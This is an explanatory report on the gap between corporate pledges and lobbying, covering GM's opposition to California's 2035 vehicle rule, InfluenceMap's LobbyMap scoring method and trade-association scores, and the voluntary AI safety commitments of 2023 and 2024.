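# Gaps between corporate pledges and corporate lobbying on climate and AI

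## Pledges, lobbying and the gap between them

The pledge-lobbying gap is the difference between what a company publicly promises and what it, or a group acting for it, asks lawmakers to do on the same matter. The idea comes from climate policy. Many large companies have promised to reach net zero, meaning they would emit no more greenhouse gas than they remove from the atmosphere, and some of them have opposed laws that would push them towards it. InfluenceMap, a think tank, has scored companies' climate lobbying since 2015. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made voluntary safety promises since 2023 and have opposed some bills on the same subjects, but nobody yet scores that gap as rigorously.

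### General Motors and California's 2035 rule

In January 2021 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, said it would make its products and operations carbon neutral by 2040. It also declared an "aspiration" to end exhaust emissions from its new cars and light trucks by 2035, according to Sustainable Brands' *General Motors, the Largest US Automaker, Plans to be Carbon Neutral*. A few months earlier, California had announced that it would ban sales of new petrol vehicles by the same year. Welch (2021), in *GM to only sell zero-emissions models by 2035*, called GM's pledge a "bold embrace" of the state's goals.

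California turned the announcement into a rule in 2022. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up 35% of a carmaker's sales in the state for model year 2026, 43% for 2027 and 51% for 2028, rising to 100% in 2035, and a company that missed its share had to pay a fine. Federal law lets California set its own vehicle standards only with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, as S&P Global explains, and the agency granted one in December 2024. Republicans in Congress then moved to cancel the waiver, and GM lobbied the Senate to do so. GM also asked its staff for help ("We need your help!"), telling them that standards out of line with the market were a serious threat to the business, as Peters (2025) reported in *GM wants to be all-electric by 2035*. The Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver on 22 May 2025. GM thanked Congress but said it was still aiming for 2035.

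Part of GM's defence is good. Only about a quarter of the new cars that Californians registered in 2024 were electric, and the share was lower in the other states that had copied the rule, so 35% for model year 2026 was a steep requirement. The rule could have cost GM billions while it was still losing money on electric cars. GM had also hedged its pledge from the start. E&E News' *GM slow-rolls its all-EV aspirations* recalls a spokesperson saying in 2021 that the date was aspirational because "we need some external things to come together also". A company can sincerely hope to be all-electric in 2035 and still object to what a state requires of it in 2026.

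This defence is weak because a binding rule with the same end date, covering every competitor, is surely one of the external factors most likely to make the goal reachable, and GM worked to remove it. Dan Becker of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, raised another objection in an interview with Peters. He said American carmakers spend $14 billion a year on marketing but very little of it on electric cars, so they are partly to blame for the weak demand they complain about.

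### What counts as lobbying

A pledge is a voluntary public commitment by a company, such as a net zero target or a promise to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Policy engagement is anything a company does to influence law or regulation. InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) uses the definition in a 2013 United Nations guide, which covers advertising, social media, public relations and sponsored research as well as direct contact with regulators and elected officials. "Lobbying" has the same broad meaning here. Legal definitions are often narrower, and one that counted only contact with officials might miss GM's email to its staff, which was meant to change Senate votes.

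Much lobbying goes through trade associations, which companies in one or more sectors fund to represent them to governments. In March 2025, trade groups wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for an end to the California waiver. A carmaker that pays dues to one of the groups that signed is, in part, lobbying through that letter. Sullivan, Black and colleagues (2022) explain why companies find this attractive in *Company lobbying and climate change*, a policy brief from the London School of Economics. Policymakers give more weight to a sector that appears united, and critics say a member can publicly distance itself from a position that it supports inside the association.

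InfluenceMap defines direct lobbying as what a company does itself and indirect lobbying as what associations and other groups do on its behalf. The literature often uses the terms differently. Sullivan and colleagues define direct lobbying as contact with policymakers, whoever makes it, and indirect lobbying as an attempt to influence them through public opinion. GM's email is indirect lobbying by their definition, but direct by InfluenceMap's because GM sent it. This report uses InfluenceMap's definitions from here on because they are more useful for comparing a company's lobbying with its own pledges.

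Lobbying can also support climate laws. Sullivan and colleagues point to the European Union's emissions trading system, which some businesses lobbied to create and others then lobbied to weaken. So knowing that a company lobbies isn't enough to tell whether its lobbying conflicts with its pledges.

### Three gaps that people confuse

Critics of corporate promises tend to run together three complaints that need different evidence.

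The most familiar complaint is that companies do not do what they promised. Evidence for this gap between pledge and conduct comes from emissions data, factories and products. GM's conduct matches its pledges better than its lobbying would suggest. It spent $11 billion on electric-vehicle infrastructure between 2020 and 2024, and in the first quarter of 2025 it sold 31,887 electric vehicles in the United States, 94% more than a year earlier. GM also reports that emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys have fallen 52% since 2018, though that figure excludes exhaust from the cars it sells. Its progress has since become harder to judge. In *GM's Mary Barra says the EV transition is still the destination* (Shontell, 2026), the chief executive said electric vehicles were still "the endgame", while the company kept a full range of highly profitable petrol models.

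*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments that AI companies made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and checks whether each of 16 companies had published evidence of meeting them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Because only published evidence counted, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and some secrecy is reasonable. None of the indicators concerns lobbying, so a company could score 100% while campaigning against AI legislation.

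A gap between pledge and lobbying opens when a company opposes a law that would require what it promised. The evidence is in documents such as letters to legislators, testimony and consultation responses. InfluenceMap's climate scores can be used to measure this gap. It can exist even when a company is acting as it pledged to, as GM's sales figures for early 2025 suggest.

Lobbying conflicts with pledges more clearly in some cases than in others. InfluenceMap's 2023 report lists the carmaker Stellantis, which has a net zero target for 2038, as an opponent of the EU's proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars and vans by 100% by 2035. That is close to a direct contradiction. The report also lists Delta Air Lines, which has a net zero target for 2050 and opposed a cap on flights at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Delta's case is less clear, since an airline can promise net zero without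 promising fewer flights. Anyone measuring the gap has to decide how closely a law must match a pledge before opposing the law counts against the company, and that choice will affect the results.

The third complaint is that companies lack candour, telling the public one thing and officials another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Companies Must Find the Courage to Back Up Statements on Climate Action* calls this a "say-say" problem, rather than the usual "say-do" one, and includes companies that stay quiet behind closed doors. The column draws on work by Ceres, a sustainability advocacy group, which checked whether companies in the S&P 100 index supported science-based climate policies and how far their positions departed from their public statements and goals. Ceres was therefore also measuring something close to the pledge-lobbying gap, which is one reason the two are confused. But a company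 can have one gap without the other. GM had no say-say gap over the California waiver, at least at the end, because it publicly welcomed the Senate vote. A company with no pledge can still say one thing in its advertising and the opposite in a private meeting. Private statements are also much harder to document, so a measure based on them would depend on leaks and lawsuits.

Of the three, the pledge-lobbying gap probably has the largest consequences, because laws also bind companies that never pledged anything. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national emissions trading system in the United States, failed in the Senate in 2010. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that this failure had a worldwide social cost of $467 billion. Company lobbying raised the likelihood of failure by 13%, which makes lobbying's share of the expected cost about $60 billion. Such figures depend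 heavily on modelling, but few companies could do that much damage by missing their own targets.

### The climate rule against it

Opposing a law is legal and often reasonable, so a gap between pledge and lobbying is a fault only if some standard makes it one. Climate policy has such a standard. In March 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Expert Group to work out what would make net zero pledges from companies, banks, cities and regions credible. Its chair, former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, wrote in her opening note to the group's report, *Integrity Matters* (2022), that these bodies "cannot lobby to undermine ambitious government climate policies", either directly or through trade associations.

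Under the group's sixth recommendation, companies must align their policy engagement, including their trade association memberships, with the goal of at least halving global emissions by 2030 and reaching net zero carbon dioxide by 2050. They should publish a list of their associations and press them to support climate action. If an association will not change, the company should have a plan for escalating the matter, with leaving as one option. The group also wants companies to name the specific policies they would need to cut their emissions fast enough. For GM, that would mean spelling out the "external things".

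The reason for the rule is that voluntary pledges were never meant to be enough on their own. Many large companies, especially private and state-owned ones, had made no net zero commitment, and the group thought that only regulation could hold them to the same standards as companies that had. A company that pledges and then fights the regulation is blocking the step its pledge was supposed to prepare for.

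The recommendation is advice that no court or regulator enforces, and the members endorsed the general thrust of their report without claiming unanimity on each point. Months earlier, Sullivan and colleagues had found a principle of consistency in several codes of practice for responsible lobbying, which says that a company's engagement, whether direct or through its associations, should match its stated commitments. The recommendation has since had some uptake, and Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that companies join by making a climate pledge, has its own version. The UN Climate Change High-Level Champions' *R20 Handbook* (2023) tells the campaign's members to align their advocacy with net zero, to influence their associations or as a last resort change membership, and to report on this at least once a year.

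The consistency principle compares a company's lobbying with its own pledge, so a company can satisfy it by dropping the pledge, as Volvo, Porsche, Volkswagen and Mercedes have all done with earlier goals for electric cars. The UN rule compares lobbying with a goal for global emissions, which does not change when a company drops its pledge.

### The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

In AI, the question concerns two sets of voluntary commitments. The White House announced the first in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight items. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models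 to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two items cover research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with 16 organisations as signatories. They included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The commitments apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose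 models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. More organisations had signed by February 2025.

Neither set is legally binding. Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments had no penalties or monitoring mechanism and outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which a later administration rescinded.

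Neither the July 2023 White House document nor the Seoul document has a clause on lobbying or trade associations. The closest provision in the White House document is a promise to join a forum for developing shared safety standards and to engage closely with governments there. The closest in the Seoul document is a promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing a company's risks. A company could oppose every safety bill before a legislature without breaking any commitment in either document.

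The White House commitments are linked to legislation. The companies said they intended to keep them in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In the preface, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The list of commitments describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and the September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the phrase. One can argue that a signatory accepted its promises as a stopgap until there was a law, and that it acts inconsistently if it then works to prevent one.

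The argument is weaker than its climate counterpart. Stating how long a promise lasts does not commit a company to supporting what replaces it, and the strongest words are the government's, not the companies'. A signatory can also say that it wants regulation but thinks a particular bill is bad, which is roughly what GM said when it asked for a single national standard. Critics can therefore accuse an AI company of inconsistency if its lobbying conflicts with its pledges, but the company has not broken any rule comparable to the UN group's sixth recommendation. The accusation became concrete in 2024, when California's legislature took up SB 1047, which would have written some of the same promises into state law.

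## How InfluenceMap scores a company's climate lobbying

Showing that a company lobbies against its own pledges requires a record of its lobbying and a standard to judge it by. InfluenceMap provides both for climate policy in LobbyMap, a free public database that scores each company from 0 to 100 using up to several hundred pieces of evidence.

### Companies, sources and questions

InfluenceMap's LobbyMap database covered about 600 companies in September 2024 and has since grown to 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to *LobbyMap Scores*. InfluenceMap picks companies mainly by size, using their three-year average rank in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. It also favours companies that have joined corporate climate initiatives and sectors central to the energy transition, such as utilities, transport, steel and agriculture. Coverage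 is deepest in North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia. An average across the database therefore describes big companies with a stake in climate law and is a poor guide to business in general. InfluenceMap assesses banks and other financial companies with a slightly different set of questions that covers financial regulation.

The analysts read only public material, so they need no cooperation from the company. They use seven kinds of source:

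- the company's websites
- social media and other channels that the company controls
- answers to the questionnaire of CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies
- submissions to government consultations and other contacts with officials, some of which InfluenceMap obtains through freedom of information requests
- reports in established news outlets
- statements by the chief executive or chair
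- financial filings and transcripts of calls with investors

Companies' own accounts of their lobbying would not be enough to score them. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* finds that nearly three-quarters of the world's largest companies report something about their direct engagement, but only 15% do so completely and accurately.

The score excludes a company's emissions and products because, as InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains, other organisations already measure them. LobbyMap therefore covers only the lobbying side of the gap between pledges and lobbying, and measuring the gap requires comparing the score with the company's pledge.

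Analysts file each item of evidence in a grid of 91 cells. The seven columns are the sources and the 13 rows are questions about policy, which InfluenceMap calls queries. Four queries cover general attitudes, such as the company's position on climate science and on the need for regulation. Seven cover areas of law: carbon taxes, emissions trading, energy efficiency, renewable energy, the energy transition, greenhouse gas regulation and carbon sinks such as forests. The last two cover how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its associations. According to *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, by the Stanford researchers Morio and Manning, each item has an excerpt from the source document, a score and a short comment by the analyst explaining the score. A link and a saved copy of the document let anyone check the excerpt.

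### The five-point scale and the weights

Each item gets one of five scores for how closely the company's position matches an outside benchmark. The benchmark is either the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, or a government's own proposal.

| Score | Against IPCC findings | Against a government proposal |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Detailed position in line with the findings | Strong support, or pressure to make the policy stronger |
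| +1 | Broadly in line | General support |
| 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| −1 | Appears out of line | No support, or support with major conditions that would weaken the policy |
| −2 | Contradicts the findings | Opposition |

A company that praises a law while asking for exemptions that would gut it therefore scores −1. In examples from an older InfluenceMap page, a company that backs a renewable energy law on condition that the government reviews it every year scores 0, a letter to a policymaker supporting emissions standards scores +2, and a lawsuit against guaranteed prices for renewable power scores −2.

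To score a cell, InfluenceMap weights each item of evidence by its importance and age. It rates importance from 0 to 10 against other items from the same kind of source on the same issue, so that a detailed submission outweighs a passing remark. In its methodology for Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large emitters to cut emissions, InfluenceMap (2024) gives heavy weight to evidence from the last one or two years and little to anything older than three, and drops evidence after five.

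InfluenceMap then weights each cell. Consultation responses and statements by top managers count most among the sources, and specific policies count more than general attitudes. The weights also vary by sector. For example, greenhouse gas regulation counts for more in a carmaker's score because it includes vehicle standards.

When a cell is empty, the software shares its weight equally among the other cells in the row. A company is therefore not penalized for staying out of a debate that does not concern it. But if a company writes to regulators in places where the letters never become public, its website, social media and press coverage determine its score for that row. This probably raises its score, since Morio and Manning found that company statements in LobbyMap lean towards support, which they attribute to companies' concern for their reputations.

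### The published scores

InfluenceMap calls the weighted result the Organization Score. A score above 75 indicates broad support for policy in line with climate science, 50 to 75 indicates a mixed position, and below 50 indicates opposition, which is stronger the lower the score. The score covers only the company's own lobbying.

Engagement Intensity measures how much a company lobbies, whichever side it takes. The software adds up the evidence, accounting for each item's importance, age and strength, so a company with hundreds of detailed submissions scores far higher than one with a few. InfluenceMap calls companies that score above 12 actively engaged and those above 25 highly active or strategic. A company below 5 gets no Organization Score. InfluenceMap treats a score that low as a sign that the company is not transparent enough, though a company that does not lobby on climate would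 also score below 5.

The Organization Score and the intensity score are best read together. A company with an Organization Score of 30 and an intensity of 6 opposes climate policy but lobbies little, while one with a score of 45 and an intensity of 40 may be doing more to stop climate laws.

The Performance Band combines the Organization Score with the Relationship Score for the company's trade associations. An older InfluenceMap page gives the overall rating as (Organization Score × (1 − W)) + (Relationship Score × W). W lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the number and strength of the company's ties to those associations, so that one or two memberships do not change the rating much. Each band is five points wide, from A+ (95 to 100) down to E− (25 to 30), and everything below 25 is an F. Climate Action 100+ counts A+ to B as meeting its criteria, B− to D+ as partly meeting them and D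 or lower as failing.

### When each benchmark applies

InfluenceMap now assesses most evidence against its default benchmark, the IPCC benchmark. Analysts use it for general statements, such as a claim about the future role of gas, and for policies that a government has not yet spelled out. InfluenceMap bases the benchmark on points where many scenarios for meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goals agree, and relies most on conclusions in which the IPCC has high confidence. It favors findings associated with the deepest emission cuts, which hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Poorer countries have separate benchmarks.

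When a company lobbies on a specific measure, InfluenceMap gives precedence to the government's proposal if it passes four tests. The proposal must come from a body with a mandate to cut emissions under the country's Paris plan. It must still be close to its original intent, not the product of a process that industry has already heavily influenced. The government must still be a party to the Paris Agreement, and the proposal must not clearly conflict with IPCC findings.

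Without the test of original intent, successful lobbying would raise a company's score. Suppose a government proposes a strict rule, industry persuades it to weaken the rule, and a company then endorses the weaker version. Measured against that version, the company would look like a supporter. The test could matter for the European Union's 2040 climate target. The European Commission recommended a 90% cut in net emissions from 1990 levels in February 2024, then considered "flexibilities" that could weaken it, according to InfluenceMap. If a company asked for those flexibilities, InfluenceMap should score the request against the original 90%, whatever the final law contains. The test does require InfluenceMap to judge how much industry influence is too much.

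### Scoring American federal lobbying now

The Paris test excludes the US federal government as a benchmark. InfluenceMap's example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "as of November 2019", when the first Trump administration gave formal notice that it was leaving the agreement. The country legally remained a party for another year, so InfluenceMap evidently counted the notice itself as a rejection of the agreement. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

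This matters most for the EPA's largest climate decision of the period. On 29 July 2025 the agency proposed to repeal its vehicle emissions standards and rescind its 2009 endangerment finding, the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which underpinned federal regulation of those gases (InfluenceMap, *US Policy Update*, 2025). It had revoked the finding by mid-February 2026 (Rives, *US EPA's tack for repealing endangerment rule hinges on legal case*, 2026). In *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), Kranz, Jenks and Dewey argue that although the EPA dropped the openly science-based part of its case, the final rule still rests on a scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are insignificant. The repeal would probably fail both the IPCC and Paris tests.

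On its page tracking the repeal, InfluenceMap therefore counts support for the EPA's proposal as negative and calls to keep the existing rules as positive. When the EPA proposed limits on power plant emissions in May 2023, by contrast, supporting the agency earned points under InfluenceMap's rules for government proposals. InfluenceMap noted that the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric appeared to support those limits.

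Using IPCC pathways instead of government proposals as the benchmark leaves analysts with more to judge. A government proposal usually contains a number and a date, while the IPCC describes pathways for whole sectors and does not set specific rules such as an American tailpipe standard for 2027. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked the EPA for "backstop" standards that would be weaker than the existing ones but better for the climate than none. InfluenceMap describes the Alliance as opposing the existing standards, which is fair, but the EPA's own proposal could not have served as the benchmark for that judgment.

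InfluenceMap says that state governments' proposals can serve as benchmarks, but an American state cannot be a party to the Paris Agreement. It is therefore unclear whether InfluenceMap now uses the government benchmark or the IPCC one to score lobbying against a Californian rule.

### From a quotation to a score

On 22 September 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's most prominent business federation, sent the EPA comments on the repeal. It wrote that it "strongly supports EPA's current efforts to revoke or revise the regulations", which it called costly and unachievable. InfluenceMap scores associations the same way as companies, and its rules turn this statement into a score in a few steps.

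The comments belong in the column for direct consultation with governments and the row for greenhouse gas regulation. The EPA's proposal would normally be the benchmark, because the Chamber is responding to a specific measure, but the proposal fails the Paris test. The analyst instead uses the IPCC's 2022 report, which stressed the need for strong government policy to cut emissions in every major sector. Calling for an end to federal limits on vehicle emissions contradicts that, so the score should be −2. If the EPA's proposal had been the benchmark, the same sentence would have scored +2.

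InfluenceMap then weights the −2. A detailed submission on one rule should rate high for importance, and it falls in one of the two most heavily weighted columns. The score will count for much less after September 2028 and for nothing after September 2030. The submission also raises the Chamber's Engagement Intensity.

Honda's comments on the same proposal are harder to score. It strongly opposed rescinding the finding, calling the proposal a "route to prolonged legal battles, possible market fragmentation, and technological stagnation", which looks like +1 or +2. But Honda also backed the Alliance's comments, which asked for weaker standards, and that looks like −1. An analyst could record two items that partly cancel out or one mixed item at 0, and the choice would affect both of Honda's scores.

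### The missing formula

InfluenceMap's older page includes an example of how a company's total score is calculated. The grid then had 12 queries and eight sources, making 96 cells. Three cells do not apply in the example, and the other 93 are worth up to two points each, so the company can earn at most 186 points. It earns 71, which InfluenceMap divides by 186 to get 38%. For simplicity, the example weights all cells equally.

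Dividing net points by the maximum does not fit the published scale, which runs from 0 for full opposition to 100 for full support. It gives 0% to a company that scores 0 in every cell, although that company has opposed nothing, and −100% to a company that scores −2 in every cell. The company in the example averages about +0.76 per cell, close to "supporting", but a score of 38% would put it in band E+, among the opponents.

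The obvious fix is to rescale the scores so that −186 becomes 0 and +186 becomes 100. The company's score is then (71 + 186) ÷ 372, or 69%, which is a C+. InfluenceMap's cut-offs fit this method, so it probably does something like this today. A company that averages 0 scores 50, the lower edge of "mixed", and one that averages +1 scores 75, where "broad support" begins.

In its current account of the method, InfluenceMap explains how items make up cells and that the cell weights always total 100%, but it gives no formula for converting the −2 to +2 scale to the 0 to 100 scale. It attributes the final calculation to its "proprietary platform". An outsider can check any single item against its source but cannot recompute the company's score from the items.

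### Is it policy neutral?

InfluenceMap describes its method as "policy neutral" because the standards come from scientists and governments. This is accurate in the sense that InfluenceMap favours neither carbon taxes nor regulation, and a company can score well by supporting whichever instrument its government has proposed.

InfluenceMap's scores depend partly on its own judgments about the goal and pace of climate action. It prefers the IPCC findings that go with the deepest cuts, although the Paris Agreement commits countries to "well below 2°C" and only to pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C. The IPCC calls its assessments relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so someone has to turn them into a standard for lobbying. InfluenceMap also judges whether a government's plan conflicts with the science. Ethical Marketing News reported that InfluenceMap found Japan's $1 trillion Green Transformation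 policy out of line with IPCC guidance, which may well be right. InfluenceMap also found that heavy industry had dominated corporate lobbying on the policy.

Companies and their advisers have objected on similar grounds. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, written by a consultancy that mediates between companies and campaigners, warns that a company which genuinely disagrees with the IPCC's policy conclusions may be able to do little to improve its rating. Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, denied sabotaging climate policy in 2020, and its director Masami Hasegawa said decarbonisation was not the only goal that mattered, according to a Financial Times story that InfluenceMap listed on its site. Both objections are sound, since a low score shows that a company disagrees with a particular standard, not that it argues in bad faith. But they carry less weight for a company with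 a net zero pledge, because it has publicly adopted the goal behind the standard.

Enagás, a Spanish gas network operator, responded to its low ranking by pointing to its target of net zero by 2040 for emissions other than those of its customers. It also said it had embraced the EU's methane regulation, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*. InfluenceMap had cited Enagás for trying to weaken the rules on detecting and repairing methane leaks. The net zero target doesn't address that criticism. The statements about the methane regulation can both be true, since a company can endorse a law and still ask for a weaker version of it.

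InfluenceMap's funding gives critics another argument. It relies on philanthropic grants, and Future 500 counted 18 disclosed funders. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls it an "advocacy group" and lists climate foundations among its donors. A programme director at one of them, the Quadrature Climate Foundation, sits on the advisory group that InfluenceMap thanks for guidance on its method. The group includes investors and climate specialists but nobody from an oil company, a utility or a carmaker.

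The IKEA Foundation is a more awkward donor because IKEA is among the companies InfluenceMap rates highest, as InfluenceWatch notes. The foundation extended its partnership with InfluenceMap in August 2023, according to its *Corporate Climate Ambition and Accountability*. It describes itself as independent of the retail business, but its money comes from dividends of Ingka Group, which owns IKEA stores, according to Oliveira's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the IKEA Foundation in 2024–2025*. None of this shows that the grant affected the score, and anyone can read the evidence in IKEA's grid. The funding is still a conflict of interest, which independent scorers would help to remove.

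### Would another analyst give the same score?

InfluenceMap claims that its system produces "identical and replicable" results whoever does the scoring. The usual test is to have two people score the same items separately and report how often they agree, but InfluenceMap's account of its method includes no such test. InfluenceMap gives analysts written guidelines for each cell and templates for entering evidence, which should help, but these don't show how often analysts agree.

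The closest thing to a check on the analysts' scores comes from an attempt to automate the assessment. In *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built with InfluenceMap, and note that much of the assessment is still manual and "susceptible to human error". When they gave a small language model the excerpts that InfluenceMap's analysts had chosen, its score matched the analysts' 34.5% of the time. In 67.3% of cases, the two scores were either both 0 or had the same sign and differed by at most one point. This is weak evidence about the analysts' reliability, because the model had only about 4 billion parameters and larger ones did better. Far stronger models now exist, so a fairer test would be cheap to run.

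The kinds of mistakes models make may be more informative than the number. Morio and Manning trained models on 7,425 LobbyMap documents and tested them on 2,354 newer ones. One frequent error was labeling a position "supporting" when the analysts had called it unclear or mixed. Two careful people might also disagree about such cases, as Honda's comments suggest. If InfluenceMap rescales its scores in the way its cut-offs imply, the step from 0 to +1 equals 25 points on the final scale. A few such disagreements would barely change an average of several hundred items, but they could move a company with little evidence by a band or more.

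Neither team could have caught errors in InfluenceMap's scores, because both treated its analysts' scores as correct. The main safeguard against errors is openness to outside comment. InfluenceMap says it has more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations about its scoring, and anyone can submit a comment on a profile. This lets a company contest an item it dislikes, but does little to catch errors that flatter the company, since it has no reason to report them.

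### What the score cannot see

InfluenceMap acknowledges that its scoring misses private meetings and undisclosed payments unless a journalist or a freedom of information request reveals them. GM's email asking its staff to help defeat the California waiver could be scored only because the press obtained it. The scoring also misses most work by think tanks and lobbying consultancies, because their clients are hard to trace. InfluenceMap has proposed adding official lobbying registers and paid advertising as sources.

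American agencies post companies' comments online, but other governments may not, and the records can be slow to appear. According to InfluenceMap, by 17 October 2025, almost four weeks after the EPA's comment period closed, the agency had posted less than 2% of the comments on the repeal of the endangerment finding. A company's score can therefore change months later even if its behaviour has not.

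The score also doesn't measure the effect of lobbying. InfluenceMap says it cannot assess how much one company influenced a particular decision. Engagement Intensity counts visible activity, so a company that publishes dozens of ineffective letters can score higher than one whose chief executive privately persuades a minister.

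## How trade associations' lobbying is counted against their members

In 2021 the French oil company TotalEnergies promised to support "policies aimed at measuring and reducing methane emissions", including through its trade associations. *French Oil Giant Backs Dozens of Lobby Groups Fighting New Methane Rules* (Marchand and Jordan, 2026) found that the company belonged to at least 32 associations that had worked over the previous two years to oppose, weaken or delay methane rules in Europe, the United States, Argentina, Brazil and Kazakhstan. At least 25 of them had supported delaying or weakening the EU's Methane Regulation, which would make oil and gas importers meet standards for leaks in their supply chains. TotalEnergies' own public position is much milder, as it says on its website that it supports the regulation but wants clearer requirements for importers.

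InfluenceMap's Organization Score covers only what a company does itself, so it would leave out most of this lobbying. InfluenceMap counts the associations' lobbying in a separate measure, the Relationship Score, which also runs from 0 to 100.

### A weighted average of associations

InfluenceMap scores each association the way it scores a company, then rates how close each member company is to the association and how powerful the association is.

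The first rating, the strength of the tie, runs from 1 to 10. A company in an association with fewer than 10 members has a stronger tie than one in an association with 200. A seat on the board or a key committee also strengthens the tie, and a chief executive who chairs the association makes it very strong. Public disagreement with the association's climate position weakens it. In InfluenceMap's example of an association with 2,000 members, the 10 on its executive committee might get a strength of 8 and ordinary members a 3. Each company's public profile shows the strength of its ties.

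InfluenceMap rates the association's power from 0 to 10, based on its size and the importance of the companies or sectors it represents. The rating is estimated from a survey of businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups who know the jurisdiction. This is probably the least firmly grounded number in the calculation, because it rests on reputation, whereas an analyst can cite a letter to justify a score for opposing a law.

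The Relationship Score is a weighted average of the associations' scores:

Relationship Score = Σ(O × S × RW) ÷ Σ(S × RW)

O is an association's own score, S is the strength of the company's tie to it and RW, for relative weighting, is its power. The sums run over all the company's associations. InfluenceMap's older page works through an example with six of them, here labelled A to F:

| Association | Score (O) | Tie (S) | Power (RW) | Weight (S × RW) | O × S × RW |
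|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 | 18.0 |
| B | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| C | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 | 28.8 |
| D | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 |
| E | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| F | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | | 213 | 103.3 |

The score is 103.3 ÷ 213, or 48.5%, so InfluenceMap's final figure of 48% is right. Its table is evidently faulty, though. The subtotals are 205% and 108%, which would give a score of about 53%, and four of the six row figures multiply the association's score by the strength of the tie but leave out the association's power.

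Association C supplies a third of the total weight because the company is so involved in it. If the company left C, its Relationship Score would rise to 52.8% (74.5 ÷ 141). Leaving B instead would raise it to 54.8%, because B is so hostile to climate policy that even a weak tie to it lowers the score substantially. The company could also stay in C and use its position to change C's lobbying. That would raise the company's score more than leaving C only if C's own score rose from 40% to above 52.8%, the average for the other five associations.

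The company could improve its Relationship Score more easily by joining a seventh association just like D. The score would rise to 55.7% while the company went on paying dues to all the others, because the score is an average. A friendly association's letter in Brussels does not undo a hostile one in Washington, so the list of associations on a company's profile is worth reading alongside the score.

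### How much the associations count

In the Performance Band, the weight W sets the associations' share of the overall rating. If the company in the example had an Organization Score of 70, its overall rating would be 65.7 (C+) with W at 0.2 and 59.3 (C−) with W at 0.5.

InfluenceMap has not published the algorithm for W, which reflects both the associations' power and the company's ties to them. Outsiders can't work out W exactly from a profile either, because the band covers five points. If the company with scores of 70 and 48.5 had a C, W could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.47. How far a company should answer for its associations is the most contestable choice in the method, and InfluenceMap makes it through W, which nobody else can check. For most purposes it is safer to read the two scores separately.

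### What associations spend

Indirect lobbying is worth measuring because trade associations spend heavily on politics. Brulle and Downie (2022), in *Climatic Change*, used tax filings to estimate that nearly 90 American trade associations active on climate issues spent $3.4 billion on politics between 2008 and 2018, about 13% of their revenue. Of this, $2.16 billion went to advertising and promotion, $729 million to lobbying in the narrow sense of contact with officials, $394 million to grants to other organisations and $105 million to political contributions.

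Associations in sectors that generally oppose climate action, such as oil and gas, coal, utilities and transport, spent about $2 billion, while renewable energy associations spent $74.5 million, a ratio of about 27 to 1. This ratio is a rough guide at best. The filings do not separate climate from other issues, so the totals include money spent on tax or trade. Brulle and Downie also sorted the associations by sector, so a utility association counts as an opponent even on a bill it supports. But better data would be unlikely to close a gap this wide.

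Nearly two-thirds of the money went to advertising and promotion. The Relationship Score leaves out paid advertising, so it misses much of what associations buy with their members' dues.

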